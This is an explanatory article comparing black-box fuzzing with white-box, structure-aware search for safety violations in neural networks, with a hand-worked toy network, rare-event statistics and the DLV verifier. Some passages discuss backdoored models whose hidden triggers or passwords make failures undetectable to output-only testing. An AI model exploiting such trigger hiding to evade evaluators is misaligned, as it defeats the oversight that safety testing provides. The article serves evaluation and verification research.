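# Black-box fuzzing and structure-aware search for safety violations in deep networks

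## Testing from outputs alone and testing with sight of the network

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. Such networks label images, steer cars and, as language models, write text. Because there are no written rules to check for mistakes, people who need to rely on a network search for inputs that make it misbehave. They can feed in inputs and look only at the outputs, or they can also use the network's internal numbers to decide what to try next. The choice matters most for failures that are hard to reach, and how much it matters depends on what "hard to reach" means.

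### Inside a small network

A network passes its input through a series of layers made up of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, the ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

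*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The network takes two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, followed by an output layer that computes a score for each of two labels. The network chooses the label with the higher score. The first hidden layer computes 4a + b, −2b and b − a. On the input (0, 1) these come to 1, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into activations of 1, 0 and 1. From these activations, p, q and r, the second hidden layer computes 2p − 7q + r, 3p + 6q − 5r and −p + 4q + 9r. These come to 3, −2 and 8, giving activations of 3, 0 and 8. The survey does not specify the output layer's weights, so suppose that label 1's score is the sum of the first two activations and label 2's score is the third. The scores are then 3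 and 8, so the network chooses label 2.

The gradient is the direction and rate at which an output changes as each input changes. Here label 2 leads by 5. Raising a shrinks that lead at a rate of 20 per unit, and raising b widens it at a rate of 5 per unit. What a tester can learn from this one run depends on access:

| Access | What the tester has for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The answer, "label 2" |
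| Grey-box | Also some internal signals, such as the scores 3 and 8 or the activations 1, 0, 1 |
| White-box | Every weight, and therefore the gradient (−20, +5) and any activation on any input |

White-box access also lets a tester establish facts that even a million black-box queries would not settle. For example, the weights show that the second neuron in the first hidden layer computes −2b. Since b is never negative, that neuron never switches on for a valid input.

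Definitions of grey-box and white-box access differ between fields. For language models, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words) and a limited view of activations as grey-box, and gradients and full control over activations as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), written for investigators of AI incidents, defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and records of tool use but nothing from inside the model. Under the definitions in the table, this is only black-box access to the network itself.

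Outside evaluators of the most capable language models often get only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues argue that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the models' vast input space, and that wider access would let evaluators miss fewer problems. They also acknowledge that wider access carries risks for companies, since log-probabilities can expose details of a model's architecture, and gradients and activations might help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

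### What counts as a violation

Identifying a violation, or counterexample, requires an agreed set of inputs, a requirement on the output, and a way to judge whether the output meets it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) formalizes the first two. If P describes the allowed inputs, f is the network and Q is the requirement, then an input x is a counterexample when P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not.

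A classifier of handwritten digits might, for example, correctly label an image of a 3. The input set is then every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, and the requirement is that the label stays "3". Strictly, a person should check whether each altered image still looks like a 3. In practice, as Huang and colleagues explain, testers instead assume that any image this close to a correctly labelled one deserves the same label. This makes judging automatic but restricts the search to small changes.

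Verification tools share a standard language for such problems, VNN-LIB, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formalizes. A query sets lower and upper bounds on each input and a condition on the outputs, for instance that the right label's score is no higher than another label's. The condition describes a failure, so a tool that proves that no input within the bounds satisfies it has proved the network safe for those inputs.

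Checking a counterexample still takes care because computers round their arithmetic. Earlier editions of the field's annual competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could in principle be right. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers now rerun each submitted input in one fixed software environment and count it as a full refutation only if the input and the recomputed output meet the specification exactly. If the output falls short by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a rival that claims a proof.

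For a language model, the input set might be every request of up to 200 words for help in making a home-made explosive, and the requirement might be that no reply contains working instructions. A person or a second model with written criteria judges the replies, and either can be wrong. The language model being tested also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request may get nine refusals and then instructions on the tenth try. Unlike with the digit classifier, rerunning the model may not settle a dispute about a counterexample. A usable definition therefore has to fix the sampling settings and state how often a bad reply may occur.

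### Random characters, and what reading the code adds

Fuzzing means testing with large numbers of automatically generated or mutated inputs. One stormy night in 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was working from home over a telephone line when noise on the line inserted stray characters into his commands and crashed well-established programs. He turned the problem into a class project, which one of three student teams completed, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025). In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to 88 standard programs and made between 24.5% and 33.3% of them crash or hang, depending on the version of the operating system. They counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a compiler that ran normally but produced the wrong output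 would pass.

Most programs immediately reject purely random input, so later fuzzers start from valid inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer repeatedly picks a seed, mutates it, runs the program and records which parts of the code ran. If the mutated input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. This method is called coverage-guided fuzzing, and in software it counts as grey-box testing.

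Random inputs are still unlikely to reach some code. Suppose a program does something dangerous only if a 32-bit input x equals 10. A random value has one chance in 2³², about 4.3 billion, of taking that branch. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) describes a tool that uses the program's code to find such inputs. The tool runs the program on any input, say x = 0, and records the condition that made the run skip the branch, "x is not 10". It then negates that condition and passes the result to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver returns x = 10, and the second run takes the branch.

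The paper's longer example fails when at least three characters of a four-byte input match the string "bad!". Starting from "good", a systematic search of this kind reaches the failure on its eighth run. The paper gives the chance of hitting it at random as about one in 2³⁰, which counts only five failing inputs. Because three matches are enough and the other byte can take any value, 1,021 inputs fail, and the chance is about one in four million. The search's advantage over random testing is therefore smaller than the paper claims, though still very large.

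White-box fuzzing is hard to apply to large programs because the number of possible paths grows very quickly and the solver cannot handle some operations. The tool still found more than 30 new bugs in large Windows applications, and a serious known flaw that extensive black-box fuzzing had missed. But according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter, no fuzzer in common use today is white-box.

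### A network has no such branches

The trick requires a branch condition to negate, and a network's code has hardly any that depend on the input. As *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains, a basic network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The underlying software does branch, but mostly on the size of the matrices, which is the same for every input, so two images can run the same lines of code and get opposite labels. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested, while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. Full code coverage therefore doesn't show that a network has been tested thoroughly.

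Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, add branches by hand, rewriting each ReLU as "if the sum is positive, return it, else return 0". Each path through the program then corresponds to a pattern of neurons switched on and off. But each branch now tests a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer instead of comparing a value with a constant such as 10, and the number of patterns grows quickly. The toy network has six hidden neurons and 64 conceivable patterns, though only four occur on valid inputs (ignoring inputs exactly on a boundary). Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, consider covering every pattern intractable for networks of practical size.

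Following one path can still help find which pixels to test first. Once the activation pattern is fixed, each output is a weighted sum of the pixels, and Gopinath and colleagues rank pixels by the size of their weights in that sum. In one image of a 3, only one pixel could change the answer to an 8 on its own. That pixel ranked 21st, while a scan from the top left corner would have reached it on attempt 346.

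A tester can use a network's slope the way they would use a program's branches. The program that checks for x = 10 behaves the same at 9 as at 9,000, so a tester who sees only its outputs can't tell when an input is close. The toy network's scores change slightly with every small change of input, and a tester who has the weights can compute which way to change the input. The slopes of real networks may not always be this helpful.

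### Depth and speed

Writers call a failure "deep" in at least three senses, and results about one need not hold for the others. The failure may be rare, meaning that an input drawn from a stated distribution has a low probability of being a violation. It may require a large perturbation, measured as the distance from the original input to the violating one. "Deep" may also refer to the network's layers, as when a search works on the later ones.

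In the toy network, violations can become much rarer while the smallest perturbation that causes one stays the same. If the network must assign label 2 to every input within 0.2 of (0, 1) in each coordinate, about 15% of inputs drawn uniformly from that region are violations. If the allowed distance is reduced to 0.16, the share drops to about one in 8,300, although the nearest violation is at a distance of about 0.159 in both cases. Perturbation size also depends on how it is measured. Huang and colleagues show a traffic light whose colour a classifier misreads after a change to one pixel. This is the smallest possible change by number of pixels, but it may be large when measured by the greatest change in any pixel's value.

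Speed is just as hard to define, because testers can measure it in queries, model calls, gradients or clock time. A query is one input whose output the tester sees. A model call is one run of any model the search needs. The search may use a second model to write the prompts and a third to judge the replies, so a single query can require three calls. A gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Clock time depends on all of these and on the hardware, since a graphics processor can run a batch of inputs at once.

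Pei and colleagues report clock time, finding on average one input that shows incorrect behaviour within a second on an ordinary laptop. The verification competition also uses clock time. Each problem has its own time limit, and the limits for a set of related problems may total at most six hours, for example 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. Query counts would be meaningless there, because a tool can spend an hour proving a property without trying any inputs.

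### Four uses of the internals

Structure-aware search covers any method that uses a network's layers, weights, gradients or activations to choose what to try next. The most familiar method follows gradients. Pei and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, the reverse of what happens in training. In the toy network, with changes of up to 0.16 allowed, the gradient at (0, 1) points toward raising a and lowering b. Changing both by the full 0.16 gives (0.16, 0.84), where label 1 wins by 4.68 to 4.64. This single gradient led to a failure that random draws hit once in 8,300 tries. However, a gradient describes the network only near the point where it is computed. Extrapolating from (0, 1) wrongly predicts that label 2 would still lead by 1 at (0.16, 0.84), because a neuron in the second hidden layer switches on along the way.

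Scoring neuron activity requires only grey-box access. The tester uses the coverage-guided loop but tracks activations instead of lines of code. Odena and Goodfellow keep a mutated input if its activations are far enough from all those previously recorded.

A tester can also change hidden-layer activations directly until the label flips, then look for an input that would produce the same change, though one may not exist. For example, forcing the toy network's dead neuron to a positive value could well change the label, but no valid input can make that neuron positive. A flip found this way therefore counts as a violation only if a valid input can produce it.

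Finally, a tool can analyze all the weights at once. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes bounds on the values each layer can take over the whole input set. If the bounds are too loose to show whether a violation exists, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and tightens the bounds for each one.

A cruder version can be done by hand on the toy network. If the inputs may move by 0.1, carrying the lowest and highest possible values through each layer shows that label 1 scores at most 4.0 and label 2 at least 5.8, so no violation exists. At 0.15, the same arithmetic shows that label 1 scores at most 5.5 and label 2 at least 4.7. These ranges overlap, so the method can't rule out a violation, although label 2 does in fact always win. Splitting the region into smaller pieces and repeating the arithmetic on each would eventually prove it. A complete verifier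 is a tool guaranteed to end with either a violation or a proof, given enough time, and it spends that time splitting regions. In 2018, Sun and colleagues described constraint solvers as limited to networks with hundreds of neurons. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 include VGG-16, an image classifier with more than a hundred million weights.

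## Why rare failures are expensive for an output-only tester

A complete verifier can split regions because it has the weights. A tester without them can always draw inputs at random, run the network and check each output, but the number of tests needed depends mainly on how rare the violations are. If the network also returns numerical scores, the tester can estimate slopes or approach a failure in stages. Both methods can save many tests, though neither works on every network.

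### Drawing inputs blindly

Suppose a fraction p of the inputs drawn from some distribution are violations. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A 95% chance of at least one hit therefore takes about 3/p draws, or three million when p is one in a million. The average wait for a first hit is 1/p draws. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that 2,996 draws are enough for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%. In the toy network, with changes of up to 0.16 allowed, a tester would need about 25,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting the failure that was found with a single gradient.

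By the same formula, after n draws without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. Ten thousand clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in 3,300, which would mean about 300 failures a day in a service handling a million requests a day. Measuring a small p takes even more draws. The typical relative error is one divided by the square root of the number of violations found, so an estimate good to 10% requires about 100 violations. If p is one in a million, finding that many takes about 100 million draws.

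How long three million draws take depends on the speed of each one. A small image classifier that processes 10,000 images a second finishes in five minutes. Testing a language model at ten replies a second, including the time to judge each reply, takes three and a half days. Because the draws are independent, splitting them across many machines shortens the wait, but the total amount of computation stays the same.

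The arithmetic holds only if the tester recognises every violation. If the judge misses half of them, the tester needs twice as many draws. False alarms can be a bigger problem. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand will produce about 3,000 false alarms in three million draws, alongside three real violations.

It also assumes that the inputs come from the distribution that matters. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. If one in a million inputs causes a failure during testing but one in ten does in use, a tester who runs 100,000 tests still has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and so of being unable to tell this model from a safe one. Srivastava proves a general bound for this situation. With these numbers, any formula for estimating the failure rate in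 use must be wrong by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

### Estimating slopes without the weights

In the toy network, label 2's lead is 5 at (0, 1), 4.8 at (0.01, 1) and 4.95 at (0, 0.99), so a tester with grey-box access to the scores can recover the gradient from these three queries. A tester who sees only the labels gets "label 2" all three times and learns nothing about the gradient.

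This method, called finite differences, needs more forward passes as the number of inputs grows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so nudging each one up and then down takes 301,056 forward passes for a single gradient. Nudging in one direction only, as in the toy example, takes about half as many but is less accurate. A tester with the weights can use backpropagation, which works back from the output through the layers, multiplying by each layer's weights once. That takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so computing the whole gradient takes roughly as much as two forward passes. At 10,000 passes a second, the tester without the weights waits half a minute for each gradient, and a search of 100 steps takes 50 minutes.

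Instead of measuring every slope, the tester can move all the inputs at once in a random direction, measure how much the score changes, and take a step along that direction in proportion to the change. On average these steps point along the true gradient, but each one is very noisy. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows that with d variables, getting within ε of the best value takes on the order of d/ε² such steps, compared with 1/ε² using true gradients. It also proves that no method using pairs of measurements can do better by more than a constant factor. Averaging about d random directions at every step brings the number of steps back to 1/ε², but each step then needs about d measurements, so the total is much the same.

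Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, similarly concludes that such methods usually need at most d times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods. The later journal version, written with Vladimir Spokoiny under the same title, states the bound for both smooth and non-smooth problems. It adds a faster method for smooth problems, whose error shrinks in proportion to d²/k² after k steps. The best gradient methods achieve 1/k², so the factor of d in the number of steps remains.

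Duchi and colleagues point out that gradients would save no computation if each component took as much work as evaluating the function once. The white-box tester's advantage therefore comes from backpropagation, which computes all 150,528 components with about as much work as two evaluations.

These bounds are only a rough guide to the search for violations. They apply to convex functions, where going downhill always leads to the bottom, but a network's scores are not convex. The tester also doesn't need to reach the bottom, only a point where the label changes, which may be close by. The lower bound describes the hardest problem in a class with noisy measurements, whereas an image classifier gives the same scores every time. If the tester cannot hold the randomness fixed between two measurements, as may happen with a language model, the number of steps can rise to the order of d²/ε². White-box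 gradients are not always reliable either, because in some defended classifiers they point the wrong way.

The number of input values can also overstate the difficulty. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces it with an "effective dimension" based on how fast the slope changes in each direction, and shows that a search needs far fewer evaluations when only a few directions matter. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) uses a related measure, the sum of the curvatures in all the main directions divided by the largest curvature. If ten directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 150,518 have a curvature of 0.0001, the measure is about 25, and the bound grows with that number instead of with 150,528. But the measure takes a lot of computation, and the paper concludes that assuming a low value offers little help in choosing a method. The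 evidence it cites for low values is indirect and comes from training, where the variables are weights instead of pixels.

A tester can also search fewer values by changing the image in blocks. Blocks of 16 by 16 pixels leave 588 values to vary, so estimating a gradient takes 1,176 passes instead of 301,056. However, the search misses any violation that needs a finer pattern.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

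Staged sampling replaces one very unlikely event with several moderately unlikely ones. It needs a severity score, a number that rises as an output gets closer to being a violation. For a classifier, the severity score can be the highest wrong-label score minus the right label's score, which reaches zero where the predicted label changes.

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million. The tester draws 1,000 inputs, scores their severity and sets the first level at the score of the 100th most severe, so that a tenth of the inputs reach it. The tester discards the other 900, then produces nine more inputs from each of the 100 survivors, one after another, by making small random changes. If a changed input still reaches the level, it becomes the starting point for the next change. If not, the tester discards it and counts the previous input again. (This rule is for inputs drawn uniformly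 from a region. For other distributions, the tester must also account for how likely the changed input is.) Together with the survivors, these make a new set of 1,000 inputs, distributed roughly like random draws that reach the first level.

The tester now sets a second level at the score of the 100th most severe input in this set, and repeats the process. Each level has a probability of about 0.1 given the one before. The sixth level is the failure itself, and the estimate is the product of the six probabilities, 0.1⁶ or one in a million. The first stage takes 1,000 tests and the other five take 900 each, for a total of 5,500. If the failure is ten times rarer, staged sampling needs only 900 more tests, while blind sampling needs ten times as many. At one in a billion, staged sampling takes 8,200 tests and blind sampling about three billion.

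The estimate is fairly rough, with a typical error of about 23% even if the inputs within each stage were independent. Blind sampling would need about 18 million draws to match that accuracy. In practice the error is larger, because inputs descended from the same survivor resemble each other. The tester can reduce this extra error by making more random changes to each new input before using it. Making ten changes to each of the 1,000 inputs at every stage raises the total to about 51,000 tests, still a small fraction of three million.

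Splitting is much older than deep networks. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described it in 1951 for simulations of particles passing through a shield, where very few particles get through. In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a version called subset simulation to estimate small failure probabilities in engineering structures. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied the method to networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They used an adaptive version from a 2011 paper by Arnaud Guyader and colleagues, which chooses the levels during the run, as in the example above. The method needs only forward passes and makes no assumptions about the network's architecture. It gives the tester a varied collection of violations as well as an estimate.

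The original algorithm never stops if a network has no violations, because the levels approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report a probability of zero. This is a statistical conclusion and not a proof, because the random changes may have missed a small region of violations.

The method works only if the score rises gradually on the way to the failure. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request unless it contains an exact password, and all refusals get the same score. In the first stage, the 100th most severe input ties with the other 999, so all of them reach the level and the estimated probability of the stage is 1. The same thing happens in the next stage. Under the algorithm of Webb and colleagues, the running estimate never falls, so the stopping rule does not end the run. The random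 changes to the inputs are no longer guided by the score, and the search amounts to blind sampling.

Choosing queries more cleverly would not necessarily help. Srivastava considers a model whose outputs are identical to a safe model's except on hidden trigger inputs. A random hash function picks the triggers, so each input has the same small chance ε of being one. Until the tester hits a trigger, the outputs give no clue where to look, so m queries succeed with probability at most mε, however the tester chooses them. If ε is one in a million, 5,500 queries have at most a 0.55% chance of finding a trigger, although the same number was enough to reach the failure in stages with a graded score. This is a worst case. A real trigger may affect nearby outputs. For example, half a password might make a refusal slightly less likely, and the tester might then get a graded score from log-probabilities,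 even though the text of the replies does not provide one.

Srivastava also constructs a case where finding a failure depends almost entirely on access to the model's weights. The input consists of two strings, and the model misbehaves only if applying a secret cryptographic function to the second gives the first. If each string has 128 bits, a random input triggers a failure with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and no feasible number of queries will find one. But a tester who managed to read the function out of the weights could pick any second string, calculate the first and trigger the failure in one query.

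A graded score can also mislead the search. If severity rises towards a point that never quite becomes a violation, most of the surviving inputs may gather there, and the search can lose a small region of real violations elsewhere at an early stage. The estimate is then much too low, or zero. Text is especially difficult because changing one word can make the score jump. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that searches over inputs often return zero for the rarest outputs, so they apply staged sampling to a model's activations instead.

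### When better aim costs too much

Suppose a random test takes one unit of compute and succeeds with probability p, while a better-aimed test takes c units and succeeds with probability q. The aimed test is more efficient only if q/c is greater than p. On the toy network, computing a gradient and checking the input it suggests uses about as much compute as three forward passes. With changes of up to 0.16 allowed, that replaces thousands of random draws. With changes of up to 0.2, random testing needs fewer than seven draws on average, so the gradient saves almost no compute.

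Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, analyse this trade-off for ordinary programs. They divide the possible inputs into groups, or partitions, in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. Random testing draws from all inputs, takes one unit of time per test, and may hit the same group many times. An idealised systematic method never repeats a group but takes c units of time per test. Random testing finds the large groups quickly and then slows down, while the systematic method continues at a steady rate.

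Böhme and Paul show that random testing is faster than the systematic method at covering groups that together contain 90% of all inputs if each systematic test takes more than about four times as long as a random one. For 99%, the limit is about 37 times. The actual limit can be lower, and in simulations with 1,000 groups, random testing reached 99% faster once a systematic test took more than seven times as long. The systematic method can take longer per test when errors are rare. When most groups each covered less than a millionth of the inputs, random testing found fewer than three of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic method could take about 100 times as long per test and still find as many.

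They also consider a program with a million paths, the least likely of which has a probability of 10⁻⁸. Random testing takes 10 milliseconds per test, and the tester has an hour. By their formula, the systematic tool is the better choice only if it takes less than about one second per test. The true break-even time can be far below this ceiling, because the formula assumes every path is as unlikely as the rarest. If all million paths were equally likely, random testing would cover about 30% of them in the hour, and the systematic tool would have to take less than about 12 milliseconds per test to match that coverage.

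Böhme and Paul advise starting with random testing and switching when the expected wait for the next discovery is longer than a systematic test takes. Their analysis is about finding many errors and leaves out methods that look for a single failing input, but the same comparison works for those methods. Suppose a white-box analysis takes 20 minutes and is certain to find a violation, while random testing runs 10,000 tests a second, or 12 million in 20 minutes. If each random test finds a violation with probability p, the average wait is 1/p tests, so the two methods take the same time on average when p = 1/12,000,000, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸. Random testing is faster on average only if failures are more common than that.

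The speed of a random test matters as much as the rarity, as the average waits show:

| Probability of a violation | Average wait at 10,000 tests a second | Average wait at 10 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

At ten tests a second, which is closer to the pace of a language model with a judge, the 20-minute analysis breaks even at a failure rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the rate for the faster network. A tester who wants a 95% chance of a hit, instead of going by the average wait, needs three times as many random tests, which raises the faster network's break-even rate to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the tester goes by the average wait but the analysis works only half the time, and can be repeated with independent results, each success takes 40 minutes on average and the faster network's break-even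 rate falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. An analysis that always fails on a particular network never breaks even there, however rare the violation.

The biggest practical difficulty is that the tester doesn't know p. Böhme and Paul predict the wait for the next discovery by fitting a curve to earlier ones, but a tester looking for a first violation has no earlier discoveries to fit. One simple policy is to test at random for as long as the analysis would take, then switch to the analysis. If the analysis takes 20 minutes and random testing succeeds within that time, the tester has lost nothing. Otherwise the search takes 40 minutes, twice as long as going straight to the analysis.

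## Searching an image classifier layer by layer: the DLV tool

A tester can switch from random tests to an analysis of the weights only if the analysis can handle the network. In 2016, few analyses could handle an image classifier. Constraint solvers were still limited to hundreds of neurons, while the first hidden layer of an ordinary digit classifier could have 21,632. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) described DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool that works through the network one layer at a time and searches by changing hidden-layer activations directly.

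DLV is now of historical interest. Its code repository, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, calls for Python 2.7, which lost official support in 2020, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN have replaced DLV. But it was an early attempt to search a large classifier layer by layer, and its developers compared it with gradient-based methods.

### Safety at a point

DLV tests one image at a time. The user picks a layer and a region around the image's activations in that layer, and the network is safe at that image if every point in the region leads to the same label. For the input layer, this is the familiar requirement that every image close to a 3 should be labelled "3". In a hidden layer, the region is a box that gives each neuron a range of values. A single point that leads to a different label makes the network unsafe at that image, however rare such points are.

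A region usually contains infinitely many points, so DLV tests a finite set of them. It starts from the image's activations, moves some of the neurons up or down by a fixed step, and checks the label. It then takes further steps from each new point until it leaves the region. If no step reaches a different label, the tool reports that the network is safe with respect to those steps.

Finding no label change at the tested points is a weaker result than safety, because a region with another label can lie between two of them. Huang and colleagues prove that the two results are equivalent if every step is "minimal", meaning that no point between its ends has a label different from both ends. Any label change then appears at a tested point.

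### From a hidden layer back to an image

DLV first selects the neurons to change, picking those whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that extreme activations carry the clearest information about the image. Huang and colleagues also tried selecting neurons using derivatives across several layers, but this was less effective in their experiments.

The rule does not depend on whether an image can produce the change. The toy network's first-layer activations on (0, 1) are 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 2/3. The 0 is furthest from the average and belongs to the dead neuron, so DLV would pick the one neuron that no valid input can change.

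DLV selects up to 150 neurons in the digit classifier and can move each one down by 1, up by 1 or not at all. That gives 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁷¹, so DLV splits the neurons into groups of five and works through the groups in turn. Each group has only 243 combinations, and 30 groups have about 7,300 in total. This treats the groups as independent, so the search misses any label change that occurs only under combinations it never reaches.

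After changing the activations, DLV has to find an image that produces the new values. It works backwards through the layers with Z3, a constraint solver, which looks for values in the previous layer that would give the required ones. If there are none, DLV discards the change.

A tester can do this step by hand on the toy network. Suppose the tester moves the first and third activations in steps of 0.5 and leaves the dead neuron at 0. Raising the first to 1.5 and lowering the third to 0.5 requires 4a + b = 1.5 and b − a = 0.5, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. This input is valid, and label 1 has the higher score on it, 5.5 to 3. Of the eight possible changes to the two activations, five have no valid input, two leave the label unchanged and this one changes it.

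If the search finds no label change in one layer, it continues in the next. The new region must cover everything the old one could produce, and the new steps must be able to retrace each old step in smaller moves. This layer-by-layer refinement is meant to put new test points between the old ones, where the search may have missed a label change.

### Nine points that miss a boundary

Huang and colleagues demonstrate refinement on a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They trained it on 5,000 points to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, and it does so with more than 99% accuracy. They tested it at the point (3.59, 1.11), allowing each coordinate to change by up to 1.

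With steps of 1, the input layer has nine test points: the original, its four neighbours along the axes and the four corners of the square. All nine get the same label, so DLV reports that the network is safe with respect to these steps. But the boundary between the two labels runs through the square, so some untested points inside it get the other label.

In the first hidden layer, the tool selects neurons 17 and 19 and computes steps for them that refine the original steps. Mapping these steps back to the input layer gives a new, unevenly spaced set of points, one of which has the other label. DLV now reports that the network is unsafe.

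The first grid in the example was too coarse, but a tester could have refined it without looking inside the network. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has only 441 points in the same square. Random draws would also find the patch with the other label unless it is tiny. Any benefit from using the hidden layers would have to come mainly where such grids are impossible, as with images of hundreds of pixels.

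### Results on images

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop against four image classifiers. One of them, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has about 600,000 weights and is more than 99% accurate. For most digit images, changing fewer than 100 of the first layer's 21,632 neurons flipped the label, and for some it took fewer than 30. Finding a violation took up to several minutes. When they allowed changes to only 40 neurons, the tool in some cases searched every layer through to the output without finding a violation, and reported the image safe.

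On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, searches took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. Search times for German traffic signs varied as much. DLV took seconds to alter an image of an 80 speed-limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30 limit with 99% confidence. Getting the network to classify a stop sign as a 30 limit took about 20 minutes and a much larger change to the image.

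The largest network was VGG-16. DLV worked on its second layer, which has 3.2 million neurons. It found one street sign unsafe after changing 6,346 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. It reported another sign safe after changing 20,000, or only 0.6%. The safe result covers only those neurons, changed in steps of 1. DLV did not examine the rest of the layer.

These searches also did not directly limit how much the image could change, because the regions were boxes of activations. DLV may therefore find an image too different from the original for a tester to assume that its label should stay the same.

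### Compared with following gradients

Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two methods that use gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, whichever makes the correct label less likely. The step to (0.16, 0.84) in the toy network was of this kind. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) computes how each output responds to each pixel, changes the one or two pixels that most favour a chosen wrong label, and repeats until the label flips.

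They ran all three methods on 500 random MNIST images. DLV worked on the first hidden layer and followed a single path, taking the groups of neurons in a fixed order. The distances appear to be averages per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. L1 is the average change, and L2 is the square root of the average squared change, which gives more weight to large changes.

| Method and setting | Label changed | Average L2 | Average L1 |
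|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, up to 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, up to 150 neurons | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, up to 450 neurons | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, pixel steps of 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, pixel steps of 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The averages include only the images on which a method succeeded, so a low success rate makes the distances look better by leaving out the hard cases. The fairest comparison is between the settings that succeeded on nearly every image, where JSMA needed smaller changes than DLV by a factor of about 2.5 in L2 and 4.5 in L1, and FGSM needed the largest changes. At lower success rates, the order of DLV and FGSM depends on the distance measure. With ε = 0.2, FGSM succeeded more often than DLV did with 75 neurons and had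 a smaller L2 distance, but its L1 distance was three times as large.

DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it targeted all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues consider the two about equally fast. FGSM was the fastest. All three methods are white-box, so the experiment doesn't show how DLV would compare with random testing or any other output-only search.

DLV did beat JSMA on one image, a 7 that both methods turned into a 3. The L2 distance was 0.14 for DLV and 0.17 for JSMA, equivalent to about 15 and 23 fully changed pixels out of 784. In this test, DLV changed the pixels directly, using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many different orders of changes and concentrates on the more promising ones. The better result therefore came from trying more paths, without using the hidden layers. Huang and Kwiatkowska later helped develop a method that uses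 a similar tree search and needs only the network's outputs.

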